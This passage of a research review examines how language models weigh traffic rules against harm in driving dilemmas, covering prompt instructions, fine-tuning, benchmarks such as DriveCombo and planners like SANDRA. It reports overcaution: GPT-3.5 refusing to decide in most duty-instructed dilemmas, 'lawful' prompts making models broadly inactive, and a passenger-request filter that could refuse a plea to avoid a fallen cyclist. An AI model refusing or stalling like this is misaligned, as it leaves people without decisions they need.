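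Both people and models often preferred the alternatives, especially the compromises, to the original options. People chose an alternative about 60 per cent of the time, whether a person or GPT-5 had written it. The 15 models chose one 41 per cent of the time when people had written the alternatives and 82 per cent when GPT-5 had. The two sets of alternatives belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap. But the gap still suggests caution about a system that writes its own options and then picks one, because the system may favour an option for its style.

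Respondents rarely chose the alternatives in advice dilemmas about safety and security. Choi and colleagues suggest that respondents favour a decisive answer when someone's safety is at stake. If so, a model might choose one of the two original outcomes in a driving emergency even when a better option was available. However, none of the results came from driving scenarios, and how often models chose the alternatives varied with the prompt.

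In head-to-head comparisons, evaluators generally preferred the alternatives suggested by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B to those written by people with postgraduate training. The models did less well on feasibility. GPT-5's reframed options won 68 per cent of comparisons overall but 44 per cent on feasibility, about the same as the human ones, and Qwen's won 34 per cent on feasibility.

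Feasibility matters far more in a car than in a written answer. When the brakes fail, a model might sensibly propose rubbing the car against a crash barrier, but this helps only if the barrier is within reach and nobody is standing in front of it. Choi and colleagues judged such proposals only as text. A driving system would have to check each one in the second or two before the collision, taking into account the car's speed, its remaining steering and the positions of everyone nearby.

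## Can instructions or training change how a model ranks rules and outcomes?

A model's default preferences matter less if a developer can replace them. The simplest way to try is to state the desired priority in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Training the model further on examples that follow the priority takes more work, but it changes the model itself.

### Instructions to follow duty or outcomes

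Engel and colleagues tested prompts on three OpenAI models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini, a newer model that reasons before it answers. They used 41 dilemmas, including many versions of the trolley problem, and asked whether to intervene in each. Intervening usually meant sacrificing a few people to save more. The models answered each dilemma between 25 and 100 times under every combination of instruction and settings, for a total of 65,575 answers.

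With no ethical instruction, the models intervened in 64 per cent of their answers, while people intervened in 52 per cent on average. Engel and colleagues then added one of three instructions. The duty instruction, modelled on German constitutional law, called human dignity "an absolute, categorical principle" and told the model to disregard how many lives it could save. The outcome instruction told it to save as many lives as possible. The balancing instruction kept dignity as the guiding principle but let the model weigh it against the number of lives.

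| Instruction | GPT-3.5 intervened | GPT-4 intervened | o3-mini intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 54% | 79% | 76% |
| Follow duty | About 14% | 70% | 13% |
| Balance the two | About 11% | 89% | 73% |
| Follow outcomes | About 82% | 87% | 82% |

The GPT-3.5 figures come from subtracting the other two models' answers from the totals.

GPT-4 largely ignored the duty instruction, while o3-mini followed it. GPT-3.5 also seems to have followed it, but it mostly refused to decide, and Engel and colleagues counted each refusal as a decision not to intervene. It refused in 69 per cent of its answers under the duty instruction and 80 per cent under the balancing one, compared with 24 per cent without an instruction. GPT-3.5 supplied two-thirds of the answers under the duty instruction, so the three-model average of 29 per cent makes that instruction look more effective than it was.

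GPT-4 was also inconsistent. In the standard trolley problem, it diverted the tram under every instruction. In another version, where the only way to stop a train is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path, GPT-4 never intervened under the duty instruction. But in a third dilemma, where a surgeon can save five patients by killing a healthy one for her organs, GPT-4 chose to kill her every time, even under the duty instruction, although this clearly uses a person as a mere means.

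The balancing instruction hardly changed how often o3-mini intervened, and Engel and colleagues conclude from this that the model was unwilling to balance duty and outcomes. That is harder to establish, because nobody has defined the right rate of intervention for a balanced decision. A rate close to the default may only mean that o3-mini was already balancing the two to some extent. Under the instruction, it chose to divert the tram in 96 per cent of its answers but to kill the healthy patient in only 24 per cent, and a person seriously weighing dignity against lives might well do the same.

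### Why a legislator would care

Engel and colleagues are interested in language models that advise judges. A judge has to apply the values that the legislature chose, even if most people disagree with them. The same should hold for a model that helps a judge, so they ask both whether the model follows a stated principle and whether it agrees with the public.

A legislature that regulates cars has the same interest. Suppose a parliament decided that a car must never steer into one person to save five, and a developer wrote this into GPT-4's prompt using the wording of the duty instruction. Results from the standard trolley problem suggest that GPT-4 would have steered into the one person anyway. According to Engel and colleagues, the models' public documentation contained no warning of this, so a regulator would have found out only by testing.

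Regulators also tend to ask for a balance. Britain's draft principles call for a car to be both safe and lawful but don't rank the two, and Reed and colleagues propose a goal function that would weigh several considerations together. An instruction to balance is harder to test than a strict one, because a regulator can't tell whether a model followed it without first deciding the right balance in each case.

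Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), in *Right vs. Right*, had more success with instructions. They gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas, most of them less drastic than a trolley problem. In one, a woman discovers her brother is cheating on his wife and must choose between honesty and loyalty. After recording each model's choice, they added a sentence stating that the value it had not chosen was more important. The five most responsive models, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, then reversed 71 to 85 per cent of their choices.

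Giving the models examples worked less well than stating the priority. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the statement with up to ten sample decisions that followed the same priority, no model reversed more than about 44 per cent of its choices. A developer who wants a car to put safety above the traffic code should therefore state that ranking, because a model may not infer it from a few examples.

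Compliance also depended on which values were in conflict. It was almost complete when truth conflicted with loyalty, but only about 60 per cent when the individual conflicted with the community. Of the four conflicts tested, the second is the closest to sparing one person rather than five, so it may be much easier to make a model prioritise honesty than to make it refuse to sacrifice one person for others.

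### Instructions to be lawful

None of these instructions mentioned the law, but one that Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested in *Pull or Not to Pull?* did. They gave 27 trolley problems from a popular website to 14 models from six developers, including OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt told the model that it was an ethics expert and, in nine of the ten versions, named a view to guide it. The model had to say whether it would pull the lever and explain why. Testing every combination gave 14 × 27 × 10 = 3,780 decisions.

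| Guiding view | Pulled the lever | Explanation conflicted with the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 5% |
| None | 66% | 8% |
| Deontology | 63% | 14% |
| Safety first | 44% | 7% |
| Lawful alignment | 37% | 7% |

Telling the models to be lawful reduced intervention by 29 percentage points, while telling them to follow deontology reduced it by only three. The models seem to have treated lawfulness as a reason not to intervene. In a problem where the model could save five people by sacrificing itself, all of the models did so when given no guiding view, but only 29 per cent did when told to be lawful. It is hard to think of a law that forbids this sacrifice, so the instruction probably made the models more cautious in general rather than leading them to apply a particular rule.

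A model that equates lawfulness with inaction could break the law when it drives a car. The duty of care can require the car to swerve around a fallen cyclist, but the model could keep it in its lane.

The models also disagreed about what obeying the law required. Ding and colleagues sort them into strict, mixed and necessity-driven groups. Two manufacturers using different models could therefore give their cars the same one-line instruction to obey the law and get different decisions about the cyclist. Writing the exceptions into the instruction would be safer.

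None of the problems involves a traffic rule, so the figures in the table don't predict how often a model would break one. The problems also aren't all choices between lives, since pulling the lever destroys the Mona Lisa in one and costs the person their life savings in another.

Ding and colleagues also checked by hand whether each explanation supported the choice. Of the 378 answers for each guiding view, the explanation and choice conflicted in about 53 under deontology, 26 under lawful alignment and 19 under utilitarianism. In the deontological conflicts, the explanation typically repeated that the model must never harm innocent people, but the choice was based on outcomes when the stakes were high. The lawful instruction changed the models' choices a great deal, yet their explanations matched those choices at least as often as usual, which would make the instruction easier to audit.

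### Personas

A prompt can also change a model's priorities unintentionally. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 on 10,000 Moral Machine scenarios. Before each scenario, the researchers assigned the model one of 14 personas, such as a conservative person or someone with a PhD. The personas formed seven contrasting pairs.

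For each pair of personas, Kim and colleagues combined the differences in the nine AMCEs into a single distance, using Takemoto's formula for comparing models with people. GPT-4o was fairly stable except when the personas were political. The distance between its conservative and progressive answers was 0.48. If that distance came entirely from one preference, the two personas would differ by 24 percentage points in how often they spared the favoured group.

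Much of the difference came from social status. GPT-4o tended to spare people of higher status when playing a conservative and people of lower status when playing a progressive. Real conservatives and progressives had given similar answers on the Moral Machine website, and none of the human groups in the comparison reversed any of the nine preferences. GPT-4o was acting out a stereotype, and its answers as a progressive were further from those of real progressives (1.16) than its answers without a persona were from those of people in general (0.85).

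The combined distance doesn't show how much political identity affected the preference for lawful pedestrians. But a carmaker might give its in-car assistant a personality, and a passenger might mention their politics to it. If the same model helped choose the car's path, either could change whom the car protects. This would be an accidental version of the "ethical knob", a setting chosen by the occupant, which Reed and colleagues oppose.

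### Training a model on a set of preferences

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) first described a set of preferences to GPT-4o in a prompt and asked it to play economic games. Its choices didn't respond consistently to the payoffs, so they turned to fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small set of new examples.

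They then trained two versions of GPT-4o, which they called rational and moral, each on 400 examples of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do badly if both betray. Each example set out the payoffs, the reasoning and the best answer.

The rational version learned to maximise its own payoff. The moral version learned to give equal weight to two things:

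value of an action = ½ × (own payoff) + ½ × (own payoff if the other player did the same)

One of the training examples has payoffs of 81 each if both players cooperate and 38 each if both betray. A player who betrays a cooperator gets 90 and leaves the other with 34. In a simplified game where both choose at once, suppose the other player is certain to cooperate. The rational version betrays, because 90 is more than 81. For the moral version, cooperating is worth ½ × 81 + ½ × 81 = 81 and betraying is worth ½ × 90 + ½ × 38 = 64, so it cooperates. Lu and colleagues describe this as Kantian, after the philosopher who asked whether a person could want everyone to act on the same principle, and a developer who chooses one policy for a whole fleet has to ask a similar question.

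Next, they gave both versions and the original GPT-4o the passenger-or-pedestrians dilemmas from the 2016 study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan. With ten pedestrians at risk, all three models answered every time that sacrificing the passenger was the moral choice. Between 74 and 79 per cent of people gave the same answer. Training made no difference to this judgement, perhaps because the original model already gave that answer every time.

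Answers differed when Lu and colleagues asked each model how willing it would be, on a scale from 0 to 100, to buy a car that saves as many lives as possible. In this dilemma, 20 pedestrians were at risk and the buyer had a companion in the car. Lu and colleagues read the human figures off a chart, so those figures are approximate.

| Companion in the car | Original GPT-4o | Rational version | Moral version | People |
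|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family member | 66 | 20 | 66 | 27 |
| Co-worker | 71 | 88 | 67 | 37 |

The moral version treated the family member and the co-worker almost alike, as expected from its training. The rational version was much less willing to buy the car for a family member. Its answers averaged 20, with a spread that is possible only if it answered 100 in about a fifth of the sessions and 0 in the rest.

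Only some of the rational version's answers are consistent with self-interest, although Lu and colleagues regard them as consistent with it. The rational version gave a score of 0 to a car that always protects its passengers, even with a family member on board, when a self-interested buyer should want that car most. The training clearly affected decisions about cars, even though none of the examples mentioned one. But the preferences the developers intended didn't reliably carry over to those decisions.

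None of these dilemmas included a traffic rule, so the experiment can't show whether training would change how a model ranks rules and outcomes. To find out, a developer could adapt the method by generating several hundred driving cases from the three ranked rules of D'Amato and colleagues, with the reasoning written out, and training a model on them. The developer could then test whether the model applies the same order to new cases, such as a blocked junction or a child on a bicycle, and whether it still does so when the question is worded differently.

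### Written codes for general models

Developers of general-purpose models also write down priorities and train their models to follow them. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) explains that Anthropic trains Claude with a set of principles it calls a constitution, which the model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. OpenAI uses a related method, deliberative alignment, to train a model to reason from written safety policies.

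Microsoft AI published a newer example, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, as a draft on 14 September 2026. It covers the models Microsoft develops itself, according to Gibson's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models, in an interview carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

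Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct puts human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used it in training when the draft was published, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027, so it is too early to know how well models will follow it.

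The ranking makes good sense for office software. If an assistant can finish a report only by bypassing a password, it should stop and tell someone. In the delivery van case, the ranking would make a car wait, because arriving on time is only a task.

It is less clear how the ranking would apply to the driverless taxi whose passenger collapses at a red light. If getting the passenger to hospital counts as the taxi's task, the taxi has to wait unless a person with authority over it permits it to go. D'Amato and colleagues would also have it wait, because no collision is imminent. Under Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, the taxi would instead drive through the light if the junction was clear and nobody else could help in time. The first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, and it outranks the second, which requires obedience to human orders.

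The disagreement comes from what each ranking contains. Microsoft's rule compares rules with tasks, but saving a passenger's life is more than a task. Anyone adapting such a code for a car would have to add preventing injury as a separate aim and decide where it ranks. They would also have to say whether "the rules" include the whole traffic code or only the limits set by the car's operators.

### Can a ranking stay fixed?

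A model may not follow even a carefully written ranking. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) represents a model's priorities as a graph. Each point is an instruction or a value, and an arrow runs from one to another if the model ranks the first above the second in a given context. Asimov's laws form a single chain of arrows, but the paper argues that a language model's graph is usually messier.

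The arrows can change direction with the context, which includes the user, the earlier conversation and outside information. A novelist may want a model to put creativity above factual accuracy, and a researcher will want the reverse.

A model's priorities can also form a loop. Suppose a model waits behind a van instead of crossing a solid line, which puts the law above saving time. It then passes a cyclist with slightly too little room because the passenger is late, which puts saving time above avoiding a small risk. Later, it crosses a solid line to give another cyclist more room, which puts avoiding a small risk above the law. Each decision is understandable, but no single ranking could produce all three. If all three considerations came up together, the decision might depend on which two the model compared first.

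Tang and colleagues argue this without reporting experiments, but other studies give it some support. GPT-4 followed the duty instruction in the footbridge case but not in the operating theatre case. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* found that ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet switched between duty and outcomes across 12 scenarios, including a car crash in which swerving to avoid a mother and her children might kill an elderly woman.

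As part of their remedy, Tang and colleagues propose that the model check the facts before it changes its priorities. If a taxi passenger claimed to be having a heart attack, the taxi could ask a remote operator to look at the cabin camera before it treated the red light as less important. If the claim was false, the taxi would return to its default ranking. This would deal with passengers who lie to save time, but it depends on the operator being right, and the remote assistant in Austin misread the school bus signals. The check would also take too long when a cyclist falls.

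Tang and colleagues accept that checking facts can't settle a disagreement about values. They consider whether a model should then refuse to answer, set out several ethical views or let the user choose its priorities in advance. All three options suit a chatbot better than a car. A car that refuses to decide keeps moving, and nobody has time to read several ethical views in the second before a crash. Letting each user choose is the same idea as the ethical knob. If someone has to set the priorities beforehand, there is a good case for having the legislature do it.

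A model's decision can change with the context while its ranking stays the same. Under D'Amato and colleagues' rules, a car crosses the solid line for a fallen cyclist but not for a parked van. The order of the rules is the same in both cases, and the conditions for each rule are part of the ranking. A model's ranking is unstable if its decision about the cyclist changes when someone relabels the options or tells the model that it is a conservative. A developer can test for this by varying the wording without changing the facts, and then restoring the original wording and changing only one fact that should matter, such as whether the opposite lane is clear.

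## How do language models handle traffic rules when they drive?

A model that spares lawful pedestrians in a written dilemma could still run a red light because it misread the scene. To drive lawfully, it has to work out which rules apply on a given street and what to do when they conflict, then choose a manoeuvre the car can complete in time. Several studies from late 2025 and 2026 test these abilities, mostly in simulators. They are about whether the car obeys the law, not whether the people it might hit do.

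### Finding the rules that apply

A traffic code has hundreds of provisions, but only a few are relevant at any moment. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) present a system that selects those provisions for Chinese roads. They split four national laws and one national standard into 310 provisions, each covering one kind of situation. They also listed 227 possible features of a scene, such as a T-junction, a stop line or a crosswalk.

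A language model decides which features are present in the situation each provision describes. Its answers become the provision's conditions. On the road, the system retrieves a provision only if the scene meets all of its conditions, so a ban on overtaking a vehicle that is signalling left applies only when there is such a vehicle ahead. The model then uses wording such as "should" and "not allowed" to sort the retrieved provisions into things the car must do and must not do.

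The model, Qwen3-8B, had difficulty matching provisions to the right features. Without help, it found 96 per cent of the features that belonged to a provision, but only 19 per cent of the features it named were correct. For instance, it often added an intersection when a provision only mentioned traffic lights. Jian and colleagues trained a short prompt for each feature. With these prompts, 76 per cent of the features the model named were correct, and it still found 95 per cent of those that belonged. On a combined score from 0 to 1, their system reached 0.80 and the best alternative reached 0.51.

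They then tested whether the system could derive the right instructions for 5,897 recorded traffic scenarios, which reduce to 896 distinct combinations of features. It scored 0.73 for required actions and 0.77 for forbidden ones, compared with 0.36 and 0.39 for the best alternatives. These scores measure how many words the system's instructions share with instructions the researchers wrote by hand, not how often a car that followed the system's instructions would be driving lawfully.

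The unaided model did well on questions from the Chinese driving test, which are worded much like the law, but scored only 0.23 and 0.15 on the scenarios. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that does well on the exam will apply the same rules on the road.

Sorting rules by wording could also cause problems outside China. In Britain's Highway Code, "must" marks a legal duty and "should" usually marks advice, so a system that treated both as requirements would be stricter than the law.

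A more basic problem is that one provision may require an action that another forbids. The system adds each instruction to one of its two lists, and Jian and colleagues describe no step for settling conflicts between them. For the fallen cyclist, it might report that the car must avoid the cyclist and must not cross the solid line, leaving the planner to choose. They think future systems will need more flexible ways to apply rules when safety may justify a temporary violation.

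The team also used the system to monitor 20 automated vehicles in a Chinese driving competition. The vehicles drove on real roads among simulated traffic, in 15 scenarios. The monitor recorded 85 per cent of the vehicles crossing lane markings illegally, and more than half failing to give way properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary driving because the scenarios were designed to provoke violations. Like California's notices of noncompliance, the monitor records that a car broke a rule but not whether the violation was justified.

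### When two rules conflict

*DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how language models handle conflicting traffic rules. It has about 70,000 multiple-choice questions based on the traffic rules of five countries, illustrated with images from a driving simulator. At the highest of five difficulty levels, one rule requires a type of action that another forbids, or two rules set speed ranges that don't overlap. The table gives the share of correct answers for five of the 14 models tested.

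| Level | Rules in the question | GPT-5 pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GLM-4.5V | Qwen3-VL 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single rule | 87% | 84% | 86% | 80% | 62% |
| 2 | Compatible rules about fixed conditions, such as signs | 84% | 82% | 77% | 78% | 59% |
| 3 | Compatible rules about other road users | 72% | 71% | 70% | 70% | 57% |
| 4 | Compatible rules of both kinds | 70% | 70% | 68% | 68% | 53% |
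| 5 | Conflicting rules | 44% | 44% | 43% | 42% | 25% |

Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The smallest model did no better than that on conflicts, and the best model was wrong more than half the time. Thirty human drivers scored above 98 per cent on a sample of questions from every level. All five models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

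Difficulty reading the images explains little of the gap. When Ma and colleagues replaced the images with written descriptions, GPT-5 pro's score on conflict questions rose only from 44 to 47 per cent. Adding more rules lowered the score more than using images did, and the model scored 35 per cent on conflict questions with five rules.

The correct answer to a conflict question depends on a fixed order of priority:

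1. Pedestrian safety
2. Making way for emergency vehicles
3. Directions from people controlling traffic
4. Traffic lights
5. Traffic signs
6. Road markings
7. Right of way between road users
8. Defensive driving
9. Emergency exceptions

Most of this order of priority is sensible, and it agrees with the Dutch rules Prakken describes, where an officer's directions override lights and signs. But Ma and colleagues cite only Chinese law for the order, although the questions cover five countries. Putting emergency exceptions last is also odd, because an exception normally overrides the rule it belongs to. British regulations let a driver cross double white lines to avoid an accident, but under this order the driver would have to obey the road marking unless a higher priority, such as a pedestrian's safety, also favoured crossing.

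The scores also don't measure how well a model protects people. Ma and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the questions, and told it that the correct answer should reflect compliance with the rules, "not simply maximum safety". In one example they gave it, a traffic cone has fallen in the car's path in conditions where the rules restrict lane changes. The correct answer is to stay in the lane, and the other options include using a brief gap in the traffic, adjusting course slightly and braking firmly to a stop. A model that always chose the action it thought safest would lose marks on questions like this, so a low score might reflect different priorities as well as poor reasoning.

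Another example in the instructions has the wrong answer in its key. An ambulance approaches from behind on a congested main road, and the driver can pull over (A), keep the current speed (B), accelerate away (C) or wait until the ambulance is within five metres (D). The explanation correctly supports A, but the key gives B. Three models checked every question that Claude wrote, and the human drivers' high scores suggest that few such errors remain.

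Training improved accuracy more than instructions did. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL answered 35 per cent of the conflict questions correctly at first. Step-by-step reasoning and passages from the rule books raised this to 41 per cent, and further training on DriveCombo questions raised it to 60 per cent. The model may partly have learned Ma and colleagues' order of priority from the answers. If so, a developer who preferred another order would have to retrain it.

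### Checking a manoeuvre before the car makes it

A developer can let a language model propose manoeuvres without giving it the final decision. In *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), the model reads a description of the scene and ranks three combinations of speed and lane, such as slowing down and staying in the lane. A separate program then checks them in that order.

For each proposal, the program estimates all the positions and speeds the car could reach at each moment while carrying it out, and removes those that would make it collide with another vehicle. If no options remain for any moment in the next few seconds, the program rejects the proposal. It can also remove positions and speeds that would break a traffic rule, once someone has written the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The car carries out the first proposal that passes. If none passes,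 it switches to a fail-safe manoeuvre, normally braking to a standstill.

Lin and colleagues used three German rules. The car must keep far enough back to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, it must not brake abruptly without a reason, and it must obey the speed limit. They calculate the required gap as follows:

gap = speed × reaction time + own braking distance − braking distance of the vehicle ahead

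Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 7.7 metres per second (about 28 kilometres an hour). The car reacts in 0.4 seconds and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, while the vehicle ahead can brake at 10. The gap must be at least 7.7 × 0.4 + 7.7² ÷ (2 × 6) − 7.7² ÷ (2 × 10), or about 5.1 metres.

In one test, a car was approaching a German junction with traffic lights, and its passenger had asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane. The program that checked the model's choices rejected this because after 2.4 seconds the vehicle ahead would have left the car no free space. It also rejected the second choice, moving right at a steady speed. The third, slowing down in the same lane, was safe for the whole period that the program checked, whatever the other vehicles did.

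When Lin and colleagues added the traffic rules, the program rejected the third choice too. The car was going too fast to restore the required gap by braking smoothly, and braking abruptly would have broken the second rule. No permitted action was left, so the car made a fail-safe stop.

The program had therefore ruled out a manoeuvre that it had just found to be collision-free. It treats rules as absolute limits, so being slightly too close to the vehicle ahead disqualifies a manoeuvre just as a crash does. A human driver would probably brake a little harder than usual and briefly accept a short gap. The fail-safe stop would also count as a violation if Lin and colleagues hadn't defined it as a good reason for braking abruptly. They had to write this exception into the rule, much as legislators do, so that the car had a lawful option.

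They also tested the system on simulated motorways. The table shows its results in dense four-lane traffic, alongside those of DiLu, an earlier driving system based on a language model. Each run had 30 time steps.

| System | Runs without a collision | Steps without a collision or violation | Distance travelled | Steps in fail-safe mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53% | 8.0 | 95 m | – |
| SANDRA, likely paths, no rules | 73% | 10.9 | 94 m | 7% |
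| SANDRA, likely paths, with rules | 97% | 19.9 | 68 m | 25% |
| SANDRA, all possible paths, no rules | 100% | 14.1 | 89 m | 7% |
| SANDRA, all possible paths, with rules | 100% | 20.9 | 70 m | 27% |

Adding the rules prevented most of the remaining collisions when the program accounted for only the other vehicles' most likely paths. When it accounted for every path they could take, there were no collisions even without the rules. This fits the forecasting argument for strict compliance, since a rule about distance protects people mainly when predictions about other drivers are wrong. With the rules, the car travelled more than a fifth less distance and spent roughly four times as long in fail-safe mode.

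Even with the rules, about a third of the steps involved a violation. In most of the simulated runs, the car started too close to the vehicle ahead, so it was breaking the distance rule before it made any decision. A program that accepts only lawful manoeuvres can't distinguish manoeuvres that would quickly correct an existing violation from ones that would make it worse. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the number of fail-safe stops would require relaxing the rules or adding a way to repair unlawful paths.

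Stating the three rules in GPT-4o's prompt only slightly changed how often it proposed safe manoeuvres. GPT-4o took an average of 5.6 seconds to answer, during which the car at the junction would have travelled 43 metres. A small Qwen3 model took 0.7 seconds. The safety check took about 0.03 seconds, and checking all 12 possible combinations was faster than asking a language model. The car can therefore find a safe manoeuvre in an emergency without the model, although the model can help it choose among safe ones to suit the passenger.

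### Telling a model to be careful

A developer might try telling the model to put safety first instead of giving it formal rules. Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* with two fairly small models on simulated motorways. Their prompt put safety before efficiency, but also told the models to drive at around 30 metres per second when this was safe.

On one of the motorways, Gemma3-12B avoided collisions in 94 per cent of runs by driving at an average of about 20.5 metres per second and never changing lanes. A conventional system that had learned by trial and error avoided collisions in 79 per cent of runs, at about 26.4 metres per second. Low speed didn't always help. Where traffic was merging, Qwen3-14B avoided collisions in only 31 per cent of runs.

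The models also did not act on specific instructions. The prompt allowed the car to speed up if it was more than three seconds from a collision in its own lane, but with six seconds available, both models kept the same speed. The prompt also told them to change lanes if a collision was less than two seconds away and another lane was clearly safe. In a case that met both conditions, they braked in their lane. However, the prompt allowed slowing down "when unsure". Anvar and colleagues did not test a prompt without the instruction to put safety first, so they can't show that this instruction caused the caution.

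*Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison using a newer and larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Before each decision, the researchers gave the model three similar driving cases from a collection of 135. They varied the guidance that accompanied these cases, and one version was based on principles from Confucian texts, such as moderation and empathy. An efficiency score of 10 means the car kept up with the traffic around it.

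| Guidance | No collision, light traffic | No collision, medium traffic | No collision, dense traffic | Efficiency, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 77% | 67% | 9.1 |
| Drive conservatively | 93% | 76% | 55% | 6.2 |
| General safety rules | 88% | 72% | 44% | 8.8 |
| Confucian principles | 93% | 86% | 72% | 8.5 |

Telling the model to drive conservatively reduced collisions in light traffic but increased them in dense traffic. Bi and colleagues suggest that the instruction discouraged lane changes and acceleration, which a car sometimes needs to avoid danger. For example, a car with too little room to stop for the fallen cyclist would need to change lanes.

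The general safety rules did worst in dense traffic, which suggests that adding rules to the prompt may not make a car safer. This isn't evidence against traffic law, because the rules were general guidance that Bi and colleagues had substituted for the Confucian principles, and the runs lasted only 30 decisions on a simulated motorway.

### Does the car do what the model says?

Some newer driving models produce a written decision and a planned path. If the two agree, an investigator can read why the car crossed a line. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) checked for this agreement in *Commit2Drive* by sorting both the decision and the path into four categories: stop, slow down, keep the same speed or accelerate.

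For MindDrive, one of these models, the text and the planned path fell into different categories in 83.5 per cent of frames in a simulator. In one run, its text repeatedly described keeping to a slow or moderate speed while its planned path accelerated, and the car hit a pedestrian. Many of the mismatches were less serious. When Zhang and colleagues checked only whether the car was giving way, by stopping or slowing down, the text and path differed in about 20 per cent of frames.

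MindDrive's text sometimes conflicted with the path it planned. In recorded scenes where the researchers could compare both with an expert driver's actions, the text was wrong in 71 per cent of these conflicts and the path in 13 per cent. This is safer than the reverse, but makes it harder to judge whether a violation was justified, because the written reason for crossing a line could describe a manoeuvre that the car never planned.

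Zhang and colleagues trained their own model to produce a path that matches its stated decision, which reduced the mismatch to 1.8 per cent on ten test routes. However, the car's actual movement over the next few seconds still differed from the stated decision in 52 per cent of frames, because the planned path kept changing.

Their system also excludes any decision that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule. For example, a car near the stop line at a red light may not keep its speed or accelerate. If a lorry with failed brakes were approaching from behind, driving through the junction might be the only way to avoid being hit, but the system would have ruled that out.

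### Has anyone tested a necessary violation?

None of these studies measures what a driving model does when it can avoid a collision only by breaking a traffic rule. The German junction case comes closest, but the car there could avoid a collision without breaking a rule, and the checking program, not the language model, made the final decision. DriveCombo includes conflicts between rules, but its models choose from written options rather than steer.

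Some designs would screen out requests to break traffic law before considering whether breaking it would reduce harm. *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) describes a system that takes spoken-style requests from passengers. It first estimates the probability that a request explicitly asks the car to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law. The system refuses if the probability is at least 80 per cent and asks for clarification if it is between 20 and 80 per cent. "Ram into the car next to us" and "cross the line, there's a cyclist on the ground" could both fail this test, although the second request is meant to prevent an injury.

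The system chooses manoeuvres, by contrast, according to their predicted consequences. For each possible action, a second model predicts where nearby vehicles will be over the next two seconds, and the program labels actions that lead to a collision or a near miss. In simulated merging, this information reduced the share of cars that crashed from 26.0 to 2.4 per cent, with each decision taking about a quarter of a second. Even a simple forecast that other vehicles would keep the same speed and direction reduced the share to 2.8 per cent. The labels cover collisions, distances, speed and lane, but not traffic violations. Qu and colleagues therefore screen requests for illegality and manoeuvres for danger, but do not weigh one against the other.

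Researchers could test this directly in a simulator by placing the fallen cyclist too close for the car to stop in time. They would run four versions, combining a solid or broken centre line with a clear opposite lane or an oncoming motorcyclist. If the car crossed only the broken line, and only when the lane was clear, it would be treating a solid line as an absolute limit. If it crossed either line when the lane was clear, but neither when the motorcyclist was coming, it would be following the ranked rules of D'Amato and colleagues. The researchers would also need to score justified violations separately, because the usual driving score in Zhang and colleagues' simulator deducts points for traffic infractions even when they prevent an injury.

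## How can the priorities be written into a driving system?

A developer who wants a car to follow particular priorities has to express them in a form that its planner can calculate with. The five main ways to do this are treating the traffic code as an absolute limit, combining the aims into a weighted score, ranking the aims strictly, arranging the rules in a rulebook, and writing exceptions into the rules.

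The methods are easiest to compare on the same two decisions. The table gives invented estimates for a delivery van blocking the lane beside a solid line and for a cyclist who has fallen ahead of the car.

| Option | Collision risk | Solid lines crossed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked lane: wait | 0 | 0 | 120 seconds |
| Blocked lane: pass the van | 0.0001 | 1 | 5 seconds |
| Fallen cyclist: brake in lane | 0.3 | 0 | – |
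| Fallen cyclist: cross the line | 0.001 | 1 | – |

Delay makes no difference in the cyclist case, so the calculations leave it out.

### Law as an absolute limit

With this method, the planner looks for the best path among those that break no rule:

choose the path x with the lowest cost J(x), provided that gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every traffic rule i

J(x) covers everything apart from the law, such as collision risk and delay. gᵢ(x) is positive if the path breaks rule i. For a speed limit, gᵢ(x) could be the car's speed minus the limit, and for a solid line, how far the car extends over the line.

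The car waits behind the van. It also brakes in its lane behind the cyclist, with a 30 per cent chance of hitting them, and would do the same if the chance were 90 per cent.

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) reviews a system that applies the limit even earlier, to the list of manoeuvres. When the system recognises a no-passing zone, it disables lane changes for overtaking. Absolute limits are attractive because a separate program can check a planned path against each one before the car moves.

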